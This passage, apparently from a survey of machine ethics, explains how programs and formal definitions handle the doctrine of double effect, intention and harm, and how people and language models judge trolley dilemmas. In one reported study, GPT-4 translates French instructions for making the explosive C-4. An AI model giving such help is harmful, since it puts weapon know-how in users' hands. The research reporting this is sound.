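This use of probability differs from the previous examples because the uncertainty is about what the agent intended. Saptawijaya and Pereira later described it as a form of argument in which new evidence can defeat an earlier judgment. But the program considers only two explanations, an intentional push and an accidental one, so it cannot conclude that the man jumped. The programmer also supplies the probability that Ian pushed the man intentionally for each combination of facts, and the program only combines these estimates.

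### Uncertainty about values

HERA can also represent uncertainty, but about what is good rather than what will happen. A robot keeps a set of causal agency models and a probability for each. Lindner and colleagues illustrated this with a deliberately absurd problem in which the robot is uncertain whether it should bake people a cake or kill three of them.

The four models cover each combination of cake being good or bad and death being good or bad. A cake is worth 1 or −1, and the three deaths are worth 3 or −3. The robot first assigns each model a probability of 0.25, then watches how people react. It assumes that people praise something with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and the reverse for disapproval.

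| Model | At the start | After someone praises a cake | After someone also condemns a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Only cake good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Only death good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Both good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The robot's belief that an act is permissible is the total probability of the models in which its ethical principle permits that act. For double effect, these are the two models in which the act's result is good:

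| Principle and act | At the start | After the praise | After the condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect: baking | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Double effect: killing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Utilitarian: baking | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Utilitarian: killing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pareto: baking | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Pareto: killing | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

A utilitarian robot learns nothing useful from the praise, because killing might be better even if cake is good. The praise is immediately useful to a robot that follows double effect, since the doctrine doesn't require it to check whether a better act is available.

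Lindner and colleagues left uncertainty about causes and intentions for future work. Their definition would allow models with different equations, so it could be used for risky outcomes. But the degree of belief that an act is permissible doesn't depend on how bad the unlikely outcome is. Suppose an act is sure to save one person and has a 10% chance of killing two bystanders as a side effect. Double effect permits the act in the model where nobody dies and forbids it in the other, so the belief is 0.9. It would still be 0.9 if the act had a 10% chance of killing 200 bystanders.

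The Rensselaer group added uncertainty to their logic in a different way. *Strength Factors* replaces plain belief with belief of different strengths, an idea adapted from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, and applies the system to the lottery paradox. In a large lottery, it seems reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but not that every ticket will. The two skiers raise the same difficulty, since we may be confident that each is guilty without being confident that both are. To use graded beliefs in double effect, a designer would still have to choose how strongly an agent must believe that the benefits outweigh the harm.

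### Measuring probable harm

Another approach is to define harm itself in a probabilistic causal model. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compared two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have a survival rate of 80%.

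Only the second treatment kills people who would have lived without it. They define harm as how much worse a person does than the same person would have done under a default action, which here is no treatment. If the people killed by the second treatment would have had the usual 50% chance of recovery without it, it harms 10% of patients, while the first treatment harms nobody. A program that compared only survival rates would not detect this difference.

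In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) count an act as harmful only if it actually causes an outcome worse than a default level of utility. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm*, extends this definition to uncertain outcomes and warns that simply adding up everyone's expected harm can give unacceptable answers. Either definition could improve the proportionality condition, but a program would still need a separate test for whether harm is a means or a side effect.

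### The agent's beliefs and the facts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what an agent ought to do given all the facts, given its beliefs, and given its evidence. It uses Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which. She ought to prescribe the cure given the facts, but drug A given what she knows, even though she is certain that one of the others would be better.

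Jill's case also shows why it can be a mistake to act on whichever option is most likely to be permissible. If HERA had one model in which drug B kills and another in which drug C does, its utilitarian principle would forbid drug A in both, since the cure is always better. HERA's degree of belief that drug A is permissible would then be 0, compared with 0.5 each for B and C, either of which might kill.

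Saptawijaya and Pereira judged acts from the agent's point of view. In their version of the Loop trolley case, fog makes the agent mistake the looping track for a straight one. The agent can still defend its decision after the fog lifts, because turning the trolley was permissible given what it knew at the time.

Saptawijaya and Pereira extended the trolley story with a man too light to stop the trolley. The agent instead pushes a heavy cart onto the track, and only later learns that a heavy man was inside. They defended the push by triple effect, on the grounds that pushing the cart, not pushing the man, caused the collision. A program that recorded what the agent knew at the time could defend the push more simply, on the grounds that the agent neither intended nor foresaw any harm to the man inside.

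Lazar's main example shows why beliefs matter even when the harm is the same. Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building for profit and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, checks have found nobody and the chance that someone is there is 1%. In the other, she hears a voice that might be a television, and the chance is 80%. Lazar argues that the killing itself is worse in the second version, because it shows more disrespect for Bruce and leaves his survival more to luck. By going ahead, Allie treats avoiding an innocent death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit when the chance is 80%, and at most 100 times the profit when it is 1%. Many philosophers would say instead that Allie is more to blame in the second version but that the killing is equally bad.

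Different conditions of the doctrine probably need different standards. Whether a harm is a means should depend on the agent's beliefs, because it depends on the agent's plan. Suppose the terror bomber kills civilians to end the war, but he is wrong about the enemy, who will fight on however many die. Under a but-for test on the true causes, the deaths would not count as a means to peace, since peace never comes, even though he killed the civilians for that purpose.

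Proportionality is better judged on the evidence, including evidence the agent could easily have gathered, than on the agent's beliefs. If only beliefs counted, Allie could make the demolition permissible by not checking the building.

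## Where the agent's intentions come from

Whether a harm is a means depends on the agent's plan, so a program has to know what the agent is trying to do. In the early systems, programmers supplied this information in one of four ways:

- **A label.** In ACORDA, a rule marks a killing as intentional.
- **A list.** In HERA, the programmer lists what the agent intends by each action.
- **A goal.** In the planning version by Lindner and colleagues, the agent intends whatever is in its goal.
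- **An obligation.** In the trolley simulations by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, the agent ought to save P1 and P2, believes that it ought to, and knows that it is in the trolley situation. A rule of their calculus then derives the intention that neither person ever dies.

Only the last method derives an intention from something else, and the programmer still has to enter the obligation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred the agent to derive the obligation from more basic premises. They entered it directly because experimenters also tell their participants to save the people on the track. The rule can derive only intentions to fulfill obligations, so a programmer modeling the pilot who hates the families beside the factory would have to enter the pilot's intention by hand.

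### Why utilities are not enough

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave two reasons why an agent's intentions can't be inferred from its utility function alone. First, most people place a high utility on winning a million dollars, but few intend to, because they know it is out of reach. Second, their two self-driving cars have the same utilities, yet only one intends to kill the dog. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggested that an intention depends at least on utility and the perceived chance of success, but left open how a motivation turns into an intention.

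The first argument shows that utilities are not enough without beliefs, so later definitions add a model of what the agent thinks it can bring about. The second argument is weaker because it works only if the car's liking for killing dogs is not part of its utility function. Leaving it out makes sense if the function measures how morally good or bad each effect is, but most of the definitions below use the agent's own preferences, which would include the liking. A double-effect check needs both the agent's preferences, to work out what it intends, and moral values, to decide whether what it intends is bad.

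### Inferring intentions from a choice

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, treated an intention as something an observer can infer from a choice. They drew each dilemma as an influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the agent's decisions, the states of the world and the agent's utilities. They assumed that the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, and that departing from the default slightly lowers utility, so the agent does not act without a reason. The agent's intention is the smallest set of nodes whose removal would change the policy it picks.

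In Switch, removing the nodes for the man on the side track does not stop the agent from throwing the switch, so his death is a side effect. Removing the nodes for the five leaves the agent with no reason to act, so it intends to save them. In Loop, the agent still throws the switch if the man's death is removed, but not if the collision is removed. The agent therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him, so this test does not solve the closeness problem.

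The method applies to whole plans. Suppose a trolley is heading towards one person on the main track. Throwing a switch sends it onto a side track towards five people, but a second switch can then send it onto an empty track. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expected people to judge throwing the first switch permissible, as long as they think the agent also intends to throw the second and save everybody.

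An observer rarely knows an agent's utilities, so the model starts with probabilities for what the agent might want, including a chance that it wants to kill the people on a particular track. It samples many possible agents, discards those that would have chosen differently from the real one, and checks what the rest intend.

Suppose an agent turns the trolley away from one stranger and onto two. An agent who valued every life equally would not do this, so participants inferred that the agent wanted to kill the two, and they rated the act as highly impermissible. When the one person was the agent's brother, they thought the agent was following a norm of valuing loved ones more and rated the act as permissible.

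To predict such ratings, the model averages two scores between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the probability that the agent intended harm and *n* the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

- The intention score is 1 / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − *p*))). It is 0.89 if the agent certainly did not intend harm and 0.01 if it certainly did.
- The lives score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3*n*)). It is 0.77 for a net saving of four lives.

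Because the model averages the scores, saving many lives can partly make up for an intended harm. The doctrine does not allow this, so a double-effect check would have to use *p* by itself and set a limit on it. The check would still count some evidence twice. In the case of the two strangers, the only sign of a bad intention is that more people die than live, and the proportionality condition already covers that.

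### Fixing the outcome in a causal model

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) expresses the idea in structural causal models. It fixes a variable at the value the act would give it, instead of removing the variable. An agent intends to affect a set of variables if fixing all of them would make some alternative at least as good as the act, and fixing only some of them would not. Among the outcomes the agent thinks possible, it intends the one with the highest expected utility. A surgeon whose operation may cure or kill a patient therefore intends the cure, even if the patient dies.

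In their main example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Going to jail is worth −200 to him. Suppose the bomb is sure to kill both of them and he has a 10% chance of going to jail, so that the risk costs him 20:

| What Louis values | Planting the bomb | Doing nothing | Doing nothing, if Rufus dies anyway | Doing nothing, if Sibella dies anyway | Doing nothing, if both die anyway |
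|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus's death at 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Each death at 50 | 80 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In the first row, Louis would not use the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, so he intends to kill Rufus. Sibella's death makes no difference to his choice, so it is a side effect. In the second row, he would still use the bomb if only one of them were going to die anyway, but not if both were, so he intends both deaths. If we tested each death separately, we would conclude that he intended neither.

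The definition can fail to count a welcome effect as intended when the effect lies further down a causal chain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who loses 1 unit of utility by studying, but gains 10 from the good grades that result and another 10 from the job they lead to. If she were certain to get good grades whether or not she studied, the job would follow and she would have no reason to study. The smallest set therefore contains only the grades, so under the definition she does not intend to get the job.

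The same fault could let a malicious pilot pass a double-effect check. Suppose he assigns a utility of -1 to flying, 10 to destroying a factory, and another 10 to the deaths of families the explosion will kill. Fixing the factory's destruction also fixes the deaths, so he does not count as intending them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner corrected the student's case by adding a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment, and a variable for the military gain would correct the pilot's, but the modeler has to realize it is needed.

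The modeler also chooses which alternatives to compare with the act. In another of their examples, an agent saves George instead of saving both Tom and Jim, because saving the two would ruin his new shoes. He intends only to save George when the act is compared with doing nothing, but he also intends to protect his shoes when it is compared with saving Tom and Jim. A check that always used doing nothing as the alternative would miss this selfish intention.

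### Direct and oblique intent in criminal law

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) started from criminal law because he thought definitions based on legal precedent would protect programmers better than ones based on psychology or ethics. His definition, in short, is that an agent directly intends a result if it aims at that result, could have chosen not to act, and could foresee that the act might cause the result.

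An agent can intend an unlikely result, so a sniper who will probably miss still intends to kill. The agent also doesn't have to want the result for its own sake, since the law treats a means as directly intended. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

Criminal law also recognizes oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent knows are virtually certain if its plan succeeds. In the standard example, from the Law Commission of England and Wales, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Under English law, this can be enough for murder.

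A double-effect check would fail if its condition on intention covered oblique intent, because it would forbid acts that the doctrine is meant to permit. In Switch, the agent knows that the man will almost certainly die if the plan works, so it obliquely intends his death, just as the strategic bomber obliquely intends the deaths of the children. The check would forbid both acts. Oblique intent has an exception for results that the agent is trying to avoid. The exception would cover a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will injure the child, and Ashton noted that such cases come close to double effect. But it does not apply in Switch, because the agent does not turn the trolley to protect the man.

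A double-effect check would therefore have to establish direct intent, which is harder than establishing oblique intent because a court can find oblique intent without identifying what the algorithm was aiming at. Ashton also expected most algorithmic crimes to be side effects. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) applies the aircraft case to the 2015 and 2018 definitions and proposes an oblique version of each.

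Ashton thought that algorithms might be easier to judge than people in one respect, because an investigator with access to an algorithm can check what it predicted, while a jury cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. But if the algorithm underestimates a risk or predicts nothing at all, an investigator using this approach might not find intent.

### Testing intentions through behavior

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revised the 2018 definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once that other action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. The destruction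 of the car is a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The full definition fixes outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent's action matters. Ward and colleagues added this restriction to correct a fault in the 2018 definition. Suppose a recommendation system earns a reward when a user keeps watching. Its reward is highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, which the system cannot cause. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends the user to keep watching only in that case, because it is the best possible outcome. The new definition instead limits this intention to cases where the system's recommendations determine whether the user keeps watching.

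They also proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal graph has a path from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. A double-effect check could use this to rule out some intentions quickly. In Switch, it could not rule out that the agent intends the man's death if the agent cares about him, because his death would then lie on such a path.

Since it is hard to see what a trained system believes or values, Ward and colleagues added a behavioral version of their definition of intention. An observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes its behavior. Ward and colleagues proved that the two versions agree if the system would maximize its expected utility after any such intervention and prefers one policy to another only when it is strictly better.

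Researchers first applied this version to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, which suggests it intended to get the coin.

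Ward and colleagues then tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023:

| Situation | GPT-4's first reply | Outcome that the researchers guaranteed | GPT-4's new reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | Call for emergency help and do not self-treat | An ambulance is on its way | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic |
| GPT-4 has the goal of making a user say "banana" | Hints at a long yellow fruit | The user has said "banana" | Stops hinting |
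| The same goal | The same hint | The user has said "apple" | Keeps hinting |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4 | Translates them | The user already knows how to make C-4 | Refuses |

By the behavioral definition, GPT-4 intended the first user to get medical help, and intended the second user to say "banana" but not "apple". The method also identified saying "monkey" as a means when the prompt stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first and changed its approach once the user had said it.

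The result in the last row is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it shows that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues offered two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it did not intend this. Or it may have known all along, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user after all.

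The same difficulty would affect a double-effect check. One could tell a system planning an air raid that the civilians near the target will die whether or not it attacks. A terror bomber would then have no reason to fly, while a strategic bomber would still want to destroy the munitions. But a system trained to avoid harm might call off either raid simply because the message mentioned dead civilians. To use the test, an examiner would need a way to make the system believe the deaths are certain without changing anything else it believes or cares about.

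### The side-effect problem in logic

In a causal model, the modeler can separate side effects from intended effects by fixing one variable and leaving the others alone. A logic of intention has to separate them in another way. In a standard approach, an agent intends whatever is true in every possible world where its intentions succeed. In Switch, the man dies in all of those worlds, so the agent would intend his death and the doctrine would forbid turning the trolley.

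*Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) discusses the problem of side effects. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may know that it will hurt without intending to be in pain. The paper gives two reasons why people do not intend everything that follows from their intentions. One is ignorance, since someone who has never heard of cysteine can intend to keep a vegan diet without intending to avoid cysteine. The other is lack of control, since people intend only what they believe is up to them.

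Earlier logicians had mostly tried to let an agent intend something without intending its consequences. Khaitovich and Özgün argue that a logic should also let an agent intend one thing without intending another that she knows to be equivalent. In one example, a monarch spends all tax money on official ceremonies. A citizen knows that her taxes are paid exactly when her paid taxes go towards ceremonies, but she intends only to pay. This matters for double effect because, in the simplest model of Switch, the five live exactly when the man dies. A logic that treated equivalent statements alike would imply that an agent who intends to save the five also intends to kill him.

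An earlier fix tied intentions to a decision problem, represented as a division of the possible worlds into options. It still cannot distinguish between two basic statements that are true in the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün imagine a clerk who has to find a ticket for train (2;13). The clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, but is thinking only about the number on the ticket.

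Their own logic treats decision problems as basic objects, and a function lists the problems that each statement helps to solve. An agent intends a statement if it meets two conditions:

1. The statement is true in every world where the agent's intentions succeed.
2. The statement is at least a partial solution to the problem the agent is working on.

Suppose the agent in Switch is working on the problem of how to save the five. "The five live" is a solution to this problem. "The man dies" is true in the same possible worlds, but the modeler lists it only under some other problem, so the agent does not intend it. The logic is hyperintensional, meaning it can treat statements differently even if they are true in the same possible worlds. It still keeps some ordinary rules, such as the rule that an agent that intends two things also intends both together.

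In this logic, an agent can consistently intend one of two equivalent statements and not the other. Which one it intends depends on the list of solutions. If a modeler also lists "the man dies" as a way of saving the five, the agent intends his death. A double-effect check would need a rule for drawing up the list. Without one, the list serves much the same purpose as ACORDA's label.

### Measures for learned agents

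Many autonomous systems learn a policy by trial and error and have no explicit goal or list of intentions. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) proposes an intention quotient, which measures how close an agent's policy is to the best policy for reaching a given set of states. A quotient above an upper threshold is evidence that the agent intended to reach them, and one below a lower threshold is evidence that it did not.

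Suppose one measures closeness on a scale from the lowest to the highest probability that any policy could achieve. A car has hit a pedestrian. Under the most careful policy, it would have hit her with probability 0.1, under the most aggressive 0.9, and under its own policy 0.7. Its quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) pairs the quotient with a measure of agency, which is how much the agent could affect the outcome. On an icy road, the probability of a collision might range only from 0.50 to 0.51, depending on what the car does. A car at 0.51 would have a quotient of 1, but this would mean little because the car had almost no influence over the collision.

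The quotient alone is not enough to distinguish a means or an end from a side effect. In Switch, throwing the switch is the best policy both for saving the five and for killing the man, so the quotient is 1 for both outcomes. To check for double effect, an examiner would need further cases in which the agent can save the five without killing the man, such as one with an empty third track. An agent that wanted only to save the five would have no reason to prefer the man's track to the empty one.

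Some learned agents also lack a model of the world. They look up an action for each situation and cannot predict the action's effects. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such agents can still have intentions. They use the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which a person intends a result if he wants it, believes that his act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A reward function can stand in for the want, and training stands in for the belief because the agent came to choose the act more often after it had led to the reward.

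Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the idea of belief too far. They also consider Duff's alternative test, which asks whether the agent would regard its act as a failure if the result did not occur. Some agents learn a value function, which estimates future reward, and a drop in this estimate could be a sign of disappointment. For an agent that only wanted to save the five, the estimate should not fall if the man on the side track jumped clear.

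On one account, a model-free agent has intentions only when considered together with the environment that trained it. An examiner would need that environment, or a good simulation of it, to find out which results shaped the agent's policy. A double-effect check would also need the simulation because the agent foresees nothing, and someone else has to predict the side effects before anyone can weigh them.

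### Whether intentions matter to permissibility

A program would not need any of these measures if intentions had no bearing on whether an act is permissible, as Judith Jarvis Thomson came to believe. She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs, and thought it absurd to tell him to work out what his intention would be. In her view, he should consider the target, the people near it and what the raid would achieve. She made a similar point about a doctor who gives a dying patient the drug she needs for her pain but hopes it will kill her. If no other doctor is available, forbidding the injection would leave the patient in pain because of the doctor's motives.

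T. M. Scanlon argued that double effect appeals to us because we confuse whether a person may do something with whether he decided well. Intentions usually bear on the second question, and we mistakenly think they also answer the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many other critics accept that the difference between intended and foreseen harm matters morally, and doubt only that the doctrine captures our judgments about particular cases.

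Defenders of the doctrine can reply that the pilot is choosing a plan as well as a movement of his hand. He can ask whether he may bomb a school so that the children's deaths will frighten the enemy. To answer, he must examine what the plan requires rather than his feelings. This reply works well for the terror bomber but less well for the doctor, because her hope doesn't change what she does.

Another reply is that intentions affect what an agent will do next, such as whether the terror bomber comes back if the children escape. Scanlon accepted that intentions can matter in this indirect way. This matters especially for software, because the same policy may control thousands of cars. A policy that assigns positive value to killing dogs may do no more harm than a normal one when a car must hit either a dog or a person, but it will behave differently when the car could avoid both.

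Ashton and Franklin give further examples from the law. Deception usually requires an intention to make somebody believe something false, and competition law often forbids conduct intended to drive other companies out of business. Nobody could apply these rules to an algorithm that had no intentions. But the examples show only that intentions matter for some wrongs, and a critic can deny that killing is one of them.

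If Thomson and Scanlon are right, a programmer could delete the condition on intention and keep a causal test for means. This would not change the verdicts on Switch and Footbridge in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulations, since the two cases differed only on that test. The pilot who hates the families would pass, as long as their deaths did not help to destroy the factory. If the test used only the facts about the raid, two bombers who hit the same depot for different reasons would also have to get the same verdict.

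## What success on trolley cases shows

The programs mostly give the verdicts their authors wanted on trolley cases, but the authors tried each one on very few:

| Program | Cases | Acts permitted | Acts forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACORDA | The six trolley cases, with two versions of Footbridge and three of Loop | The acts in Switch, Man-in-front and Collapse Bridge | The acts in Footbridge, Drop Man and, under double effect, Loop |
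| Answer set program (2015) | One setting with two possible actions | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man |
| HERA | Three dilemmas with two options each | Throwing the switch, throwing the man overboard | Lying |
| Planning version | Switch and Footbridge | Turning the trolley | Pushing the man |
| Deontic cognitive event calculus | Switch and Footbridge | Switching the trolley | Pushing the man |

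Of these five programs, only ACORDA was tested on Loop, the case that divides people most. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated only two of the Harvard survey's 19 scenarios and left out the survey's more closely matched pair, Loop and Man-in-front.

### Why these tests are easy to pass

The same people wrote the rules and translated the stories into facts, and they knew which verdicts they wanted. They set no cases aside for testing the finished rules. Pereira and Saptawijaya defined an appropriate decision as one that conforms to what most people decide, and they replaced their ranking rule to get the decisions they wanted in one variant of Footbridge. This is a normal way to develop a program, but the resulting verdicts are not predictions. Lindner and colleagues chose HERA's three principles because the principles give different verdicts on the three dilemmas in the paper, so the dilemmas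 illustrate the software more than they test it.

The cases also come from the literature on the doctrine, and researchers designed some of them to separate means from side effects. A program with any reasonable test for means should do well on such cases, but so might a program with no such test. The table compares the verdicts that Pereira and Saptawijaya wanted with those of three simpler rules (P for permitted, F for forbidden):

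| Rule | Switch | Footbridge | Loop | Man-in-front | Drop Man | Collapse Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted verdict | P | F | F | P | F | P |
| Never push anyone | P | F | P | P | P | P |
| Never make anyone fall | P | F | P | P | F | F |
| Never kill a heavy man | P | F | F | P | F | P |

The last rule is absurd, but it gets all six cases right because the man is described as heavy only when his body has to stop or slow the trolley, and ACORDA's facts include the same descriptions. The rule would give the wrong verdict in a version of Switch with a heavy man on the side track. ACORDA has a similar weakness in Man-in-front, where its verdict depends on how the programmer describes the man. Most of the other programs faced only two trolley cases, Switch and Footbridge, and a simple ban on pushing would get both right.

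In trolley cases, the outcomes are also known in advance and the options are few. Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* describes a more realistic problem. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck, too close for an autonomous car to stop. If the car swerves right, it will bounce off parked cars and probably still kill her. If it swerves left, it will miss her, but the oncoming drivers may not be able to brake in time. Any death would be a side effect, so the condition on means doesn't rule out either swerve. The choice depends on proportionality under risk, which trolley cases barely test.

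### What the cases are good for

The best argument for using trolley cases is also their simplicity. If a program gives the wrong verdict in a realistic driving task, the fault could lie in its sensors, predictions, values or ethical rules. In a matched pair like Loop and Man-in-front, a wrong verdict points to the program's test for whether a harm is a means. Psychologists use matched cases for the same reason.

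A simple case can also expose serious errors, since a formalization that cannot handle Switch is unlikely to handle harder cases. Working through Switch by hand shows that neither HERA's published definition of a direct consequence nor the cognitive calculus's printed condition F2 covers prevented deaths.

The cases are most informative when a programmer changes one fact and keeps the rules the same, as Saptawijaya and Pereira did with the fog in Loop. Other researchers can try further changes because the HERA software is online and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord released their prover and the axioms for both simulations.

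### Predicting which dilemmas people find hard

Kuhnert and colleagues used causal agency models, the format behind HERA, to predict which dilemmas people would find hard, and these predictions could have turned out wrong. Their experiment used Switch, the overloaded boat and a dilemma about a pregnant woman. Treating her saves her triplets but kills her, while without treatment she lives and they die.

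In Switch and the pregnancy case, acting kills somebody who would otherwise have lived, and the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagree about doing nothing. They agree in the boat case, where the biggest person dies either way. Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that people would find Switch and the pregnancy case equally hard and the boat case easier.

Sixty people recruited online saw the dilemmas in pairs. For each pair, they chose which decision was harder, assuming that they should aim to save lives.

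| Pair | Chose the first as harder | Chose the second as harder |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and Switch | 30 | 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 | 22 |
| Switch and boat | 44 | 16 |

The results fit the prediction, but not all are strong. Kuhnert and colleagues reported the 38–22 split as significant at the 0.05 level, but an exact two-sided test gives a *p*-value of about 0.052. The 44–16 split is much clearer. The even split does not prove that Switch and the pregnancy case are equally hard, because with 60 people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%. Participants also rated how much harder their chosen dilemma was, and these ratings showed no significant differences.

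The experiment included only one dilemma of the easier kind, the boat, so some other feature of that story might explain why people found it easier. Kuhnert and colleagues also modeled a hijacked airplane that will kill its passengers whether or not the military shoots it down, but they did not ask participants about it. They called their results preliminary and wanted to repeat the study with more people and better-matched stories.

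Even a perfect result would have supported the causal models more than the doctrine of double effect. HERA's version of the doctrine permits acting in all three dilemmas, so it gives no reason to expect the boat dilemma to be easier.

The theory also makes a prediction about HERA's lying robot that seems unlikely to hold. The utilitarian and Pareto principles disagree about whether the robot may refrain from lying, just as they do about refraining in Switch. The theory therefore predicts that people will find it harder to decide whether to lie to Mr. Smith for his health than whether to throw a man into the sea. A short survey could test this.

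### Judging people and robots

A program could match people's verdicts about human agents and still not do what people want from a robot. Malle and colleagues examined this in 2015 in two online experiments with 316 people. In their story, four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes in a coal mine. A repairman or a repair robot can divert the train, which will kill a single miner on another track. Scheutz and Malle give these results:

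| | Human diverts the train | Human does nothing | Robot diverts the train | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called it wrong (second experiment) | 49% | 15% | 13% | 30% |
| Average blame, from 0 to 100 | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |

More people condemned the human for acting than for doing nothing, but the reverse was true for the robot. None of the four conditions of double effect depends on what kind of agent is acting, so a program that applies them cannot reproduce this difference. The doctrine also permits the agent to divert the train but does not require it. A robot that did nothing would comply, but more than twice as many people would think it had done wrong than if it had diverted the train.

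Scheutz and Malle then changed the story so that the harm was clearly a means. Hitting the single miner now slowed the train, which saved the other four. Among 199 new participants, 36% of those who judged the diversion called it wrong, compared with 16% of those who judged inaction. This time it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a robot.

One interpretation is that people judge robots differently only when the harm is a side effect. But Scheutz and Malle acknowledged that readers could have taken the harm in the 2015 story as either a means or a side effect, perhaps as a means when the human acted and a side effect when the robot did. The new story also put more emphasis on saving lives. Scheutz and Malle had expected people to judge the new version more harshly, but the share who called the diversion wrong was only slightly higher than the 30% in the earlier work.

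*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, reports three studies of a national security dilemma. The results suggest that people apply the same norms to artificial agents as to humans but blame them to different degrees.

### Generated cases for language models

A language model can take a dilemma in ordinary English as input, so a programmer does not have to translate it into facts and rules. But the model's training data probably included the famous trolley cases and their usual verdicts, so researchers need new cases to test whether it can apply the distinction between means and side effects.

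Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) generated 400 test items for *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. They began with a causal diagram and varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether the agent could have avoided it, and whether the agent acted or failed to act. GPT-4 then filled in the details for 50 stories, each with eight versions. In one story, an architect renovates a park, so residents can't use it for a while.

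One hundred people judged ten of the stories, which involved only mild harms because severe ones can hide other effects. People rated harm as a means less permissible than harm as a side effect, but only by 0.09 points. Whether the harm was avoidable made a difference of 0.24 points. The language models GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same two patterns.

These model results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful because it can produce many matched cases. Its one serious weakness is that the example items about means contain the words "as a means to", so a reader does not have to work out the causal structure. The phrase serves much the same purpose as ACORDA's label for intentional killing. GPT-4 also could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote the stories, so people had to supervise that step.

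### How recent models judge trolley cases

Language models often reproduce the familiar contrast between Switch and Footbridge. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports this contrast and attributes it to what the models have learned about how people discuss personal force, perhaps reinforced by safety training. If that is correct, the models may be following a rule about pushing people rather than one about using them as a means.

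The wording of the question also affects the answers. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), GPT-4o refused to endorse the push in 97% to 100% of its answers, while models that reason before answering endorsed it 43% to 71% of the time when the prompt described the scenario. One model answered "yes" to every version of the Switch question, even one that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so the verdict that looked right in the other versions may not have depended on the dilemma.

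Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fifteen were trolley problems or similar cases, including Switch, Footbridge, Loop and a double-effect case. With their reasoning modes off or at the lowest setting, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. Madur described agreement on the other 21 as near chance, but this is partly because he selected them for disagreement. His figures imply that on about 15 of them, only one model dissented.

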